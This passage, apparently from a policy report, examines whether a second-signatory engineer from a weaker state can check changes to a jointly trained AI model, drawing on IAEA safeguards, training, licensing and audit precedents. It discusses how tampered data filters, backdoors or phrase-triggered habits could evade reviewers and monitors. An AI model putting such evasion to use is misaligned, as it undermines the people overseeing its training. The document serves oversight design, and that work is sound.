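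By most accounts, specialists who knew the American calutrons helped identify the Iraqi parts from photographs. A younger engineer who had spent a career on modern enrichment plants might not have recognised them. The relevant knowledge was also decades old, and even someone who had operated a calutron at 18 in 1945 would have been about 64 by 1991. Similarly, reviewers in the code-review experiments who missed a flaw often lacked knowledge of that kind of flaw.

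However, a lack of skill doesn't explain why the inspectors found nothing before the war. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation and Safety* (1993) concluded that the agency had lacked the access, mindset, support from member states and information to investigate properly, and did not list technical skill. Mindset is the closest item to skill, since inspectors who expected only to confirm a declaration had little reason to ask what was in other buildings. Even calutron veterans would probably have found nothing if they had visited Tuwaitha in 1989 under the same rules.

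In North Korea, the IAEA had the skill but lost its access. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2005) reports that the agency sampled equipment at declared facilities between 1992 and 1994 and concluded that North Korea might have separated plutonium until much later, and in much larger quantities, than it had declared. North Korea restricted the inspections in 1993 and never let the agency resolve the discrepancies. A more recent example is Iran, where inspectors were unable for nearly a year to verify enriched uranium that the country had already declared (IAEA, 2026).

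| Case | What inspectors could examine | What mainly held them back |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq before the war | Declared reactor fuel | Access, and the habit of checking only what Iraq had declared |
| Iraq after the war | Almost any site, despite obstruction | Concealment, and equipment that few people could recognise |
| North Korea, 1992–94 | Declared facilities and samples from their equipment | Access, after the samples had revealed a discrepancy |
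| Iran, 2025–26 | None of the enriched uranium at issue | Access |

A joint project that blamed every missed fault on its second signatory's lack of skill could spend money on training that doesn't fix the problem. Suppose State B trains its engineer for two years, but the project's rules let him see only the altered lines of a filter and the proposer's note. He still couldn't count the security reports that the filter removes, because he couldn't open the discarded examples. State B should therefore settle what its engineer may open, copy and run before it decides how much training he needs.

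More access can also require more skill. In 1997, the IAEA's Board of Governors approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that states can choose to adopt. It gives inspectors more information and lets them visit other buildings at nuclear sites, as well as places where they suspect undeclared work. An inspector with these rights has to decide where to go and understand what she sees there, which is much harder than counting containers.

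### Losing experts faster than training them

By 2005, GAO was warning of a "looming human capital crisis" at the IAEA. Of the agency's 75 senior inspectors and top safeguards managers, 38 were due to retire within five years. They included several uranium enrichment specialists, just when the agency needed their skills more than ever to detect secret programmes. In 2004, the agency considered fewer than 10% of applicants for inspector posts well qualified. It wanted people with six years of nuclear experience who also knew about enrichment or about reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used fuel. Agency officials said only a limited number of countries had such people.

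The agency caused some of the shortage itself by making staff retire at 62, following United Nations policy, and rarely making exceptions. An age limit like this would have excluded everyone who had worked on the wartime calutrons. In 2003 the agency asked the United States for an expert in analysing environmental samples, then wouldn't hire him because he was 62. The United States paid him to work for the agency as a part-time consultant instead, which cost more.

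The agency was also slow to replace people. It often started recruiting only after a post became vacant, and hiring averaged about six months. One senior technician's post at its laboratory stayed empty for more than two years. New staff had advanced degrees and work experience, but agency officials said they usually needed another one to two years to become fully capable. If an expert leaves before the replacement arrives, the expert can't pass on their knowledge in person. Arms Control Today's *GAO Calls for IAEA Improvements* reports that a "less than optimal" training process made the shortage worse.

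The 2005 audit relied partly on American officials, who had an interest in placing American experts in jobs and consultancies. It also predicted a loss of expertise without measuring one. The agency had recently uncovered undeclared nuclear activities in Iran, South Korea and Egypt, so its inspectors could still detect some undeclared activity.

By 2024, GAO was more concerned about money and new kinds of nuclear plant. Since the 1980s, the IAEA has mostly kept growth in its regular budget at or below inflation. When prices rose sharply in 2022, its Director General asked for a 9.9% adjustment for the following year and got 4.9%. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* allows no nominal growth, despite rising demand for the IAEA's services.

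IAEA's *Personnel* (2025) reports that 199 of the agency's 1,335 regular professional posts were vacant in June 2025, up from 144 two years earlier, because budget constraints had delayed recruitment. These figures cover the whole agency, not only safeguards. In the Department of Safeguards, 30 professional staff will reach retirement age between 2025 and 2027. That is about ten a year, far fewer than GAO feared in 2005, though others will leave when their contracts end.

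The agency also needs new kinds of knowledge. IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) lists unfamiliar facilities the agency is preparing for, including floating reactors, underground stores for used fuel, and reactors fueled by molten salt or large numbers of pebbles. An inspector can count the fuel assemblies at a conventional reactor but can't count molten salt fuel, because it is a liquid.

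IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) sets out where the agency most wants outside help. Its 17 top priorities include safeguards for advanced reactors, enrichment plants, and nuclear-powered ships. Below these, the full list includes staff expertise in gas centrifuge plants, which use the main modern method of enrichment, and ways of preserving knowledge when staff leave. Two decades after GAO's warning, the agency is still asking for help with enrichment expertise. This is some evidence for premise 4, since even a well-established body with a clear mission finds it hard to keep rare skills. But the agency has kept inspecting plants all over the world in that time, so it must be getting enough expertise from somewhere.

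### Where the agency finds its experts

Under the IAEA's statute, the most important consideration in hiring is to secure "the highest standards of efficiency, technical competence, and integrity". Subject to that, the agency must give due regard to members' contributions and to recruiting from as many parts of the world as possible. The order matters because hiring for competence conflicts with recruiting widely. After 2004, the agency tried to recruit people with experience of enrichment and reprocessing from facilities in just five countries. In June 2025, 108 of its 180 member states had at least one national in a regular professional post, and members keep asking for wider representation.

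A joint project has less freedom in choosing people, since the second signatory must come from a different state than the proposer. But it could likewise put competence ahead of national representation. If State B's nominee fails a competence test, the treaty could let State C's engineer sign until State B finds someone better. State B would lose some prestige, but a more competent engineer would check the model.

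The agency employs most professional staff on fixed-term contracts and normally expects them to leave after about seven years. This brings in people with recent experience of operating nuclear plants, who may then take their knowledge of safeguards home. It also forces out people who have only recently become very good at the job. In June 2025, 83 professional staff were already on their final contract. Some people stay much longer, such as a manager in GAO's 2005 report who had to retire after 25 years at the agency.

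New inspectors take a six-month course with ten modules. Eleven people completed it in the year to June 2025, and another eleven started in March. A class that size could roughly match the number of people who retire from the department in a year, but a new inspector can't replace decades of experience. The agency held 34 of its 78 staff training sessions that year outside Vienna, mainly at nuclear facilities in member states. It says these sessions rely heavily on the facilities and people those states provide. Inspectors need access to a pond of used fuel to learn how to measure it, and the agency has no nuclear power plant of its own.

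Member states also help through formal support programmes. The United States set up the first in 1977, and by January 2024, 23 countries and the European Commission had one. The agency identifies a need, such as a new detector or a training course, and asks one or more programmes to meet it. Germany's programme, for example, trains inspectors to work at enrichment plants, and Australia's uses two laboratories to analyse samples. GAO explains that the agency does little research itself because member states see research as their own job.

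If the agency lacks a skill or can't afford it, a government can pay for a "cost-free expert" to work there for one to seven years. In 2022, member states' voluntary contributions paid for 35 of these experts and 24 junior officers. They worked on subjects such as nuclear fuel cycles, training and data evaluation. But the agency pays its inspectors only from the regular budget, to which all members must contribute, because voluntary money could stop at any time. The rule also means that no single government pays the salary of the person who carries out an inspection.

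This division of labour would suit a joint project. A fund that every member contributes to could pay State B's signatory, while individual governments pay the experts he calls on. He would then be less vulnerable if one government withdrew its money during a dispute.

### The price of borrowed expertise

The agency depends heavily on the states that supply its experts, above all the United States. Between 1998 and 2004, the US government provided an average of 83% of voluntary cash contributions for safeguards. In 2022 it provided $17.6 million of the $27.4 million total, or about 64%. Of the 410 support tasks in progress that year, the United States had 105, three times as many as the next largest contributor, the European Commission. Russia had 12 and China 3. If the US government lost interest, the agency would still have its inspectors but would have trouble replacing the laboratories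 and specialists who support them.

This problem would be worse in a joint project. The NPT allows the United States to have nuclear weapons, so the agency applies safeguards only at selected American facilities, and American experts therefore mostly help it check other countries. In a joint project, State A would have the most expertise to lend, and it also proposes most of the changes. If State B borrowed its advisers from State A, the second signature would add very little independent judgement.

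Germany's example is more encouraging. It has no nuclear weapons, so its enrichment plant is under safeguards, yet it trains the agency's inspectors to work at such plants. In principle, it could teach them to overlook a weakness it wanted to exploit. But the inspectors also learn from specialists in other countries and see enrichment plants elsewhere, which would make it harder to keep them misled. When the agency wanted a standard way to estimate how quickly a state could build a secret nuclear facility, it consulted experts from 13 countries and the European Commission, including Russians and Americans, who have little reason to cover for each other.

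The second problem with borrowed expertise is that most states may not be allowed to check it, because some knowledge is too dangerous to share. The NPT forbids the five nuclear powers it recognises from helping anyone else make nuclear weapons, which includes explaining how to design a warhead. The agency therefore can't teach weapons design to all its inspectors. When its work in Iraq turned up evidence about weapons design, it relied on specialists from states that already had nuclear weapons, and most member states had to trust conclusions that their own nationals weren't allowed to check.

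The same restriction applied at the Security Council. In December 2002, Iraq submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages on its weapons programmes. The five permanent members received the full text, but the ten elected members received a version without the most sensitive technical details.

A joint project might need similar restrictions. To test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, engineers need questions and answers that they would not want to share widely. State A might also refuse to explain a training method that gives its own companies an advantage. Secrecy is easier to justify in the first case, but in both cases State B's engineer would be signing something he isn't allowed to understand.

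The restriction is more tolerable for nuclear weapons because the United States, Russia and China all have the knowledge. If one of them misrepresented a warhead drawing, a rival could say so. Nobody could contradict State A about a secret that it alone knew. In a joint project, at least one state that has reason to distrust State A should therefore see anything State A withholds from the others. If State A refuses, the project should treat the change as unchecked.

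### Refusing an inspector

Under the standard safeguards agreement, the IAEA needs a state's consent to assign a particular inspector there. The state can reject a proposed inspector, or withdraw its acceptance later, without proving that the person did anything wrong. The agency must then propose someone else. If a state's repeated refusals obstruct inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board of Governors.

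States have legitimate reasons for wanting the right to reject individual inspectors. An inspector might be a spy, or come from a country with which the state is practically at war. But the right also lets a state remove the people most likely to catch it breaking the rules. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, said they made up about a third of the agency's core group of most experienced inspectors in Iran, and included experts on enrichment. Iran was within its formal rights. The agency could send other inspectors, but it couldn't quickly train replacements who knew the Iranian plants as well.

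State A could do the same to a second signatory who asked too many good questions. It could say he was a security risk and suggest that State B send another engineer. Everyone would still have followed the two-signature rule, but the chance of catching tampering would have fallen. State B has few good engineers, so one or two refusals could remove most of its ability to check for tampering.

A joint project could reduce this risk by settling security objections before an engineer starts work. It could also require any replacement to do at least as well on the same test of planted faults, and stop the relevant changes until a replacement who meets that standard arrives. State A would then delay its own work by objecting to a good signatory. It might still object if it wanted badly enough to tamper, but the other members would see the delay and could ask why State A accepted it.

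### How far the comparison holds

Inspectors have a great advantage over a second signatory because nuclear material doesn't vanish. If 8 kg of plutonium leaves a store, the store contains 8 kg less. The engineer from State B can check that a data filter's totals add up, but the totals will add up even if the filter has removed thousands of useful reports of security flaws. Nobody has defined a "significant quantity" of lost training examples, because the harm depends on what the model would have learned from them.

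Inspectors also usually have more time than the second signatory. The agency estimates how long a state would need to acquire material for a bomb by each route. It classes anything up to two years as near term, and checks the faster routes more often. It can send a sample to a laboratory, ask a government for an expert, and return to the plant with more questions. It reports what it finds, and other bodies decide what to do. The second signatory has to decide before a change goes ahead, perhaps within a day, while thousands of chips stand idle. Unlike an inspector, who can't shut down a plant, he can stop the change himself.

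These differences weaken the case for an unskilled second signatory. The IAEA's success with declared material shows that people can check a more expert operator if they know what to count, but not that they can judge a new scoring model. The search for undeclared activities is a closer comparison, because in both cases the checker has to think of something the other side has left out. It is also the part of safeguards that depends most on rare expertise. The 2005 GAO report noted that, even with the agency's stronger powers, a determined country could hide a weapons programme.

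Nobody knows how often inspectors miss a secret nuclear programme. In 2005, the IAEA measured its performance by results such as how much declared material it had accounted for and whether it had carried out its planned inspections. GAO found that the agency had no system for measuring how well it detected undeclared activities, and agency officials acknowledged that such detection was difficult to measure. The agency now has internal committees review its evaluations of states, and special teams re-examine a selection each year. These reviews can find careless reasoning, but they can't show how many secret plants have gone undetected.

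An AI laboratory can test second signatories by planting faults for them to find, whereas the IAEA can't build a secret enrichment plant in a member state to see whether its inspectors find it. The agency does run regular comparison exercises to test the network of laboratories that analyses its samples, which includes 26 qualified laboratories besides its own. A state that lends the agency a laboratory has to show that the laboratory's results are good, and a joint project could reasonably require a state to show that the second signatory it nominates is competent.

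The agency's preparations for new reactors suggest another way to help the signatory. Because changing a finished plant can be very expensive, the agency tries to influence the design early, for example to ensure there is space for its cameras. In Finland, it has been checking the design of an underground store for used fuel during construction. These checks, for which inspectors allow years, are the nearest they come to judging something new before it operates.

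State B's engineer could similarly join the discussion when State A first decides to replace a filter's scoring model, which would give him time to find an expert if he didn't understand the change. But after weeks of working on the filter with State A, he may come to think of it as partly his own and be less willing to refuse it.

Knowledge of AI may also go out of date faster than nuclear knowledge. The calutron veterans could still recognise the equipment more than 40 years later because the physics had not changed. An engineer who last worked on a frontier model three years ago may never have seen the methods that State A now uses. The IAEA needs one to two years to train someone with nuclear experience to be a capable inspector. If State B's engineer took as long to learn how to check reward settings, State A might have changed its methods before he finished.

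## Training the weaker side's engineers

Training its own engineers is the most direct way for State B to acquire the skill that, according to premise 4, it can't get in time. How long the training takes depends on what the engineers will be signing.

| Signing points | What the second signatory must learn | Main way to learn it | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of weights | How to compare fingerprints on equipment State B trusts | A demonstration | A day |
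| Training code and choice of checkpoint | The laboratory's programs and tests, and how they usually go wrong | A course, then practice on past changes | Weeks to months |
| Data mix and reward settings | How a change in data or rewards alters the finished model | Work on several training runs | Probably more than a year |

The times are estimates for a capable programmer, because nobody appears to have measured how long it takes to learn to judge changes to a frontier model well. If the estimates are roughly right, premise 4 is false for the first two rows and may be true for the third.

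### Knowledge that is hard to write down

Data mixes and reward settings take longest to learn because experienced engineers judge them partly by tacit knowledge, which they can't fully put into words. Someone who has watched several large runs may sense that a reward will teach the model a bad habit without being able to state a rule for it. In the 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. He found that none had succeeded from published papers alone, and that those that did succeed had been in touch with people who had already built one.

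It is unclear how much of frontier training is like this. Some of the knowledge may be unwritten only because engineers never needed to write it down, and AI tools now give them a reason to. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 software developers at Microsoft and found that they were turning tacit knowledge into written context and standards for AI to follow. If State A's engineers do the same, State B could ask to read their files. But instructions for an AI tool may leave out the reasons behind them, and the survey covered software development in general, not large training runs.

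State B's engineers can also learn a lot from small models. Training one small model with the old filter and another with the new one might take an afternoon, and an engineer who has made a hundred such comparisons will have some sense of what filters do. However, some effects appear only in large models, and if the joint project completes one frontier run a year, an engineer who spends two years there will see only two.

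The nearest published figures are planning assumptions. Bodkin and colleagues expect outside auditors to need about two weeks to get to know a laboratory. They also suggest two months as a reasonable time for a team to regain its understanding of an important system after its expert leaves. Both figures, like the IAEA's one to two years for a new inspector, are for people who already know the field. State B would therefore save the most time by nominating people who have already trained models, even small ones.

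### Courses, secondments and past changes

A course is the cheapest form of training and can reach many engineers at once. It works well for the kind of knowledge that helped in the code-review experiments, where reviewers did better if they had heard of a particular flaw. But it passes on little tacit knowledge, and if State A writes the course, State A decides which faults to mention.

A seconded engineer from State B would join State A's team for a year or so and help prepare changes. This is probably the best way to pick up tacit knowledge, because he would see how experienced colleagues react when something looks odd and which ideas they drop before anyone has to sign. But he could also come to share the team's assumptions and become less willing to refuse its changes. Bodkin and colleagues would bar auditors from examining work they had contributed to or supervised. A joint project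 should likewise bar a returning engineer from countersigning any change he helped prepare.

The third method is supervised practice on past changes. An instructor shows the trainee an old change as it looked on the day, the trainee decides whether to sign it, and the instructor tells him what it did to the model. At ten changes a day, he would review 200 in four weeks, as many as a signatory who receives 40 a month sees in five months. The instructor can also make faults far more common than they are in real work. If a quarter of the 200 changes are faulty, the trainee sees 50 faults in a month. If 1 real change in 1,000 has been tampered with, he would need about a century on the job, at 40 changes a month, to see 50 such cases.

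Most faults in the archive will be honest mistakes, so instructors would have to write some tampered changes themselves. They also can't use old faults that nobody noticed. A trainee used to finding a fault in every fourth change may reject too many sound ones when he starts work, so his training should end with a long series in which nearly every change is sound.

If State B can provide only one of the three, it should probably choose practice on past changes, because the trainee rehearses the decision he will have to make and is scored on it. Engineers who will sign data mixes and reward settings need a secondment as well.

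### What training may fail to teach

A trainee can complete every exercise and still learn little, particularly if AI does some of the work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. All used Python regularly, and more than half had been coding for at least seven years. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

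The programmers with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the quiz on average, about three-quarters of a standard deviation, and did not finish significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill closest to a second signatory's job. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the unaided programmers learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves. Experience didn't seem to protect people, since the unaided group did better on average at every level of experience.

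How people use the assistant may affect how much they learn. Seven participants asked it only about concepts and solved their own errors, and they averaged 65% on the quiz. Four had it write all the code and averaged 39%, and another four, who kept asking it to fix or check their code, averaged 24%. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own methods, so the better learners may have asked better questions. According to Anthropic's summary of the trial, a quiz taken straight after the task may not predict long-term skill. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, which is much weaker than the models of 2026. A stronger model might explain things better or leave the learner with even less to do.

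*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that controlled studies repeatedly find that AI help can improve people's immediate performance while their later unaided ability stays flat or falls, though the result depends heavily on how they interact with the AI. State B's trainees should therefore do much of their practice without AI, even if State A's engineers rarely work that way.

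A short course might also teach an engineer just enough to make him overconfident. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. In most rounds, they then received randomly right or wrong advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

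Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI using a short quiz, their experience, and how much they had heard about the subject. People with the lowest scores had a 20% chance of changing their answer after advice from the AI. The chance was 25% for people with somewhat more background and 16% for those with the most.

A second signatory who moved from the bottom of this curve to the middle would defer slightly more. But Horowitz and Kahn measured people's background rather than assigning it, so they can't show that a course would move anyone along the curve. Few participants knew much about AI, and only 25 answered both quiz questions correctly. The programmer from State B would start well above most participants. Changing an answer wasn't always a mistake, since the advice was sometimes right.

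A later comparison is more encouraging about training. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at the US Army academy at West Point with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample, who had done the same task. The cadets knew more about AI and changed their answers less often, 6.5% of the time compared with 11.6%. (The paper's summary statistics give higher rates, 14% and 23%, but in a similar ratio.) The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer if they had read that the adviser had been extensively tested, while this information made almost no difference to the comparison group.

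A second signatory should learn to respond to evidence of reliability. The cadets did so, but their education in AI may not be the reason. They were also much better at recognising aircraft, getting 77% of the practice rounds right compared with 52% for the public. Horowitz and Kahn had already found that people who did well in practice were less likely to follow the AI. The two surveys were also three years apart. If skill at the task explains much of the difference, State B should spend its time on practice with real changes rather than on general lessons about AI.

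### Examining engineers before they sign

Training doesn't always work, so a joint project should grant signing rights based on demonstrated skill rather than attendance. The most direct test is to have the candidate review changes with planted faults typical of the signing point where he will work. The test must also include sound changes, or he could pass by rejecting everything.

A short test would let too many weak candidates through. Suppose candidates must find at least half of the planted faults to pass. With ten faults, an engineer who typically notices 30% of them has a 15% chance of passing, and one who typically notices 60% has a 17% chance of failing. With thirty faults, these chances fall to about 2% and 10%. A test with thirty faulty changes and sixty sound ones would take nine working days at ten changes a day, which is long for an examination but short compared with a year's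 secondment.

Engineers should do part of the test without AI, and someone has to supervise that part. In an early pilot of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about 25% still did. The researchers moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings.

Supervised tests may also reveal differences that ordinary work hides. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, points out that two programmers can produce the same AI-assisted work although only one has learned the skill. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming website that doesn't enforce limits on AI, and linked them to the entrants of two international contests that ban AI and supervise competitors in person. The results are consistent with the idea that the contests' qualifying rounds admit people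 who use AI to support their practice and exclude those who use it instead of practising. This evidence is indirect, and contest problems have clear right answers, while reward settings often don't.

Nuclear reactor operator licensing is a more developed model. In the United States, a candidate must pass a written examination and an operating test, which includes handling faults in a simulated control room. The licence covers a particular plant and lasts six years, and the operator must take another operating test every year. An operator who has worked too few shifts in a quarter must complete at least 40 hours under supervision before taking charge of the controls again.

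A joint project could issue a separate licence for each signing point, so that an engineer who is good at reading training code does not automatically get to sign reward settings. It could also suspend the licence of anyone who hasn't reviewed changes recently. Methods change far too quickly for a six-year licence, so a new test every year and after any major change of method would be more sensible.

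American plant owners may draft the written examination, although the regulator has to approve it. State A might similarly have to help write the second signatory's test, because nobody else knows State A's methods well enough. But somebody else should choose the faults included in the test, because State A could otherwise leave out the kind it planned to use.

Bodkin and colleagues cite operator licensing as a precedent for testing people's understanding, but note that licensing concerns engineered systems whose principles are well understood. An examiner knows the right response to a stuck valve, but the right response to a new reward setting may be unknown until a model has been trained with it. Examiners would therefore have to test candidates on changes whose effects somebody has already measured, and these will tend to be older or smaller than the ones the candidates will sign.

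### Comprehension audits

A test with planted faults doesn't show whether the engineer understands the changes he signs once he has his licence. Bodkin and colleagues' proposal, which they call comprehension audits, would check this kind of understanding in the people who make changes. It works as follows:

1. Independent auditors follow the laboratory's work and select a contribution, such as a new dataset or a change to the training recipe. They pick some contributions because they are important or show signs of careless review, and others at random.
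2. The auditors study the code, experiments and records without telling the engineers. They then call a meeting at short notice, so that nobody has time to cram.
3. The engineers explain the contribution in an oral examination of perhaps ninety minutes. They may use software to find and display their work, but they have to answer from their own understanding. The auditors ask follow-up questions to expose rehearsed answers.
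4. The auditors grade the answers as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. One critical gap is enough for a failure.
5. After a failure, the laboratory must pause the release of anything that depends on the contribution until the engineers have put the problem right and the auditors have confirmed it. The engineers can appeal, but the pause continues in the meantime.

The engineers must thoroughly understand the design, how they arrived at it, and how the code behaves. They also need to know the main findings and the analysis of results well, though in less depth. They don't have to explain the root causes of the model's behaviour any better than the rest of the field can.

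Auditors can learn a good deal from a small random sample. If engineers fail to understand a quarter of their contributions, nine audits have a better than 90% chance of finding at least one failure. If they fail to understand only 5%, it takes 45 audits to pass 90%. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take the auditors about 1,000 hours and the laboratory 150. They acknowledge that there is no real-world experience with the method and that its grading rules are immature.

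The auditors pass the proposer's team if at least one member can answer each question. The second signatory signs alone, so if the auditors examined him, he would have to answer every question himself or say whose advice he relied on and why. He also knows only what State A has shown him. If he couldn't explain how State A chose a threshold, the auditors would need to find out whether he failed to ask or State A refused to tell him.

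The questions would need to be different too. The programmer from State B could have explained perfectly what the filter's code does and still missed the lost security reports. A saboteur who had written the filter could easily pass an ordinary comprehension audit, because she would understand it better than anyone. An examiner should ask the programmer what harm the change could do, how he would know whether that harm had occurred, and what he looked at before he signed.

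In one of the paper's invented examples, an engineer gets an odd result on a benchmark, reruns the test, and reports only the second result. She can list possible causes of the odd result, but she can't justify leaving out the first run. She still passes the audit, which fails people for not understanding their work but not for poor scientific judgement. That distinction makes sense for the people who make changes, since it encourages them to be open about their mistakes. But a second signatory's main job is to exercise judgement, so the same answer from him should count as a failure.

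When a team fails an ordinary audit, its own work stops, but here the pause would stop State A's work because State B's signatory had failed. State A would therefore want the examiners to be lenient, and State B could hold up the project by sending somebody incompetent. It would be better to suspend the signatory's licence, have a qualified engineer from another state review what he recently signed, and pause only the changes that nobody else is qualified to check.

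The auditors need expert knowledge too and, like State B's advisers, they shouldn't come mainly from State A.

### Teaching a rival's engineers

State A may not want State B's engineers to become this good, because someone who can tell which reward settings will work can also choose them for his own government's model. The risks of cooperation listed in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) include helping a rival catch up with the leader and exposing sensitive information about strategic technology. The paper notes that American companies' joint ventures in China significantly boosted the Chinese technology industry. It also mentions Microsoft Research Asia, whose first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI.

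Know-how is harder to control than chips. State A can stop delivering chips, but an engineer it has trained keeps what he learned and can teach it to colleagues at home. Training would also make him more capable of sabotage. Bucknall and colleagues warn that cooperation may give a partner the chance to hide a backdoor in shared infrastructure.

State B can reply that two-person control protects State A from this last danger, because State B's engineer can't change the model alone either. It can add that know-how is of limited use without chips, most of which State A supplies. State A can also benefit from what engineers elsewhere learn. In 2015, a team at Microsoft Research Asia introduced deep residual networks, which greatly advanced deep learning everywhere. State B's strongest argument is that it is paying for a joint model. If its engineers aren't allowed to learn enough to check that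 model, it is buying a product from State A and taking State A's word for what is in it.

State A's concern is most serious for data mixes and reward settings, where judging a change takes much the same knowledge as designing one. At other signing points, the two kinds of knowledge are easier to separate. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues explain that this was possible partly because the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. Teaching engineers to compare fingerprints or count what a filter removes is similarly harmless.

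For the harder signing points, the obvious compromise is to train State B's engineers on older models. State A would reveal methods it has moved beyond. Many lessons should carry over, such as how a scoring model can mark down good answers for a bad reason, but details like the right size for a particular setting probably won't. The project could measure how well the training carries over by planting faults in both old and recent changes. Suppose an engineer examines 80% of changes, always refuses when he notices a fault, and notices 60% of the faults in old changes but only 40% in recent ones. He would sign 52% of the faulty old changes and 68% of the faulty recent ones, which is a real loss but still much better than signing every change.

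State A could also limit the number of people it trains, or ask them not to work on State B's own frontier models for two years afterwards. The most sensitive details might be out of date by then. But State A would have to rely on State B to enforce the rule, and State B might have only a few people with the right skills.

State A therefore has considerable control over whether premise 4 is true. If it refuses secondments and keeps recent changes out of the training material, State B's engineers may never learn to judge reward settings in time. State A could then dismiss their refusals as uninformed. The other members should settle the terms of training before they commit their money, because State A will have less reason to agree to them afterwards.

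## Giving the second signatory better tools

State A can refuse to train State B's engineers, but it would find it harder to keep good software from them. If a program can do part of the checking, the second signatory doesn't have to learn to do that part, and premise 4 is false for that part. The simplest tools replace little more than care and patience, while the most ambitious, which are also the hardest to trust, would replace experience of frontier training.

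### Showing that the approved change is the one that runs

The fingerprints that a signatory compares at release are codes calculated with a cryptographic hash. Changing a single character of a file changes its code completely, and with a modern hash, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code. The second signatory can use hashes long before release. For the filter change, he could hash the filter program, the new scoring model, the settings and the two million candidate examples, then sign all four codes. The machine that runs the filter would recalculate the codes and start only if none had changed.

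This stops the proposer from getting a signature for one filter and running another. Someone still has to decide which files the signature must cover. If the engineer from State B signed only the filter program, State A could swap the scoring model, which does most of the filtering. But a competent engineer can write the list of files once and reuse it for later filters.

The check also depends on whether the machine that calculates the hashes can be trusted. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that could run only code both parties have approved, without giving either party access to sensitive data. The paper warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. Until the chips improve, State B would need its own people in the machine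 room and its own computer to calculate the hashes.

Even then, the faulty filter's codes would all match.

### Repeating the work and comparing the results

State B can also run the filter itself. If the program uses no randomness, it should keep exactly the same 1.2 million examples, and State B can check this with one more hash. Training a small model twice may produce different weights even when both runs are honest, because chips can add the same numbers in a slightly different order each time and the rounding differences grow. The signatory therefore has to compare test scores and know how much they normally vary. If five re-runs score between 70.8 and 71.6, a reported score of 71.3 is believable, but 73 needs an explanation.

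Scher and Thiergart suggest that states could verify each other's computing work by re-running parts of it in a data centre that all of them trust not to leak secrets. They call such shared infrastructure "a tall order". A joint laboratory has an advantage because its members already share a building, but State B would still need some machines that State A's staff don't administer.

A re-run can catch an invented result, but it can't show whether the proposer chose the right test. If State B did its own trial runs of the faulty filter, they would also score better on the usual tests.

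Comparing behaviour can reveal an effect that the note leaves out. The signatory trains one small model with the old filter and one with the new, gives both the same questions, and has a program list the subjects on which their answers differ. Suppose the first model reports 80% of the security flaws it sees, and the second 72%. If the comparison has 10,000 questions spread evenly over 500 subjects, each subject gets 20, and the first model would typically report 16 flaws and the second 14, a difference nobody would notice. The signatory would need about 440 questions on that subject for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop with a standard statistical test.

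Testing many subjects also produces false alarms. At the usual 5% threshold, about 25 of the 500 subjects would seem to differ by chance. A second round with fresh questions would clear most of them, but security reports would have less than a one-in-ten chance of reaching that round. A habit that depends on a secret phrase would have almost no chance, unless one of the questions contained the phrase.

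For the filter, it is much easier to count what the program removes, since losing 89% of the security reports stands out against an average loss of 14%. A change to the reward settings removes nothing he could count, so the main tool there is comparing behaviour, and somebody has to choose which subjects get 440 questions.

### AI assistants that review and explain

An AI assistant might make that choice by listing fifty kinds of good answer that a scoring model might wrongly mark down, then sorting the removed examples into those categories. Sorting errors would make the result less accurate. If the assistant recognised every security report but also mislabelled 1% of the other examples as security reports, the apparent loss would fall from 89% to 32%. That is still more than twice the average, so a signatory who read the table carefully could ask about it.

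Nobody appears to have tested how well AI assistants review changes to a frontier training pipeline. The nearest evidence comes from ordinary code. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three of Anthropic's models review 90 AI-written fixes to Django, a framework for building websites. All the fixes had passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were classed as wrong after stricter tests and a later recheck. At the highest effort setting in the study, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, accepted 25 of the 55 wrong fixes and rejected 2 of the 35 correct ones, at about 12 cents a review.

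A human signatory with those results would have *b* = 0.45 and *a* = 0.94. If the same rates held for tampering and 1 change in 1,000 had been tampered with, the tampered share of approved changes would fall to about 0.48 in 1,000. The smallest model, Claude Haiku 5.5, accepted 64% of the wrong fixes at medium effort and rejected 20% of the correct ones. At those rates, the share would fall only to about 0.80 in 1,000.

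The labels in this study are open to dispute. For 32 of the 55 wrong fixes, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked, so some of the reviewers' apparent mistakes may have been correct judgments. Two of the three authors work for a company whose product uses AI reviewers. A more serious limitation for a joint project is that nobody had designed the faults to deceive. Shen and colleagues cite another test in which an AI judge detected deliberately deceptive security patches with an average accuracy of only 55.4%.

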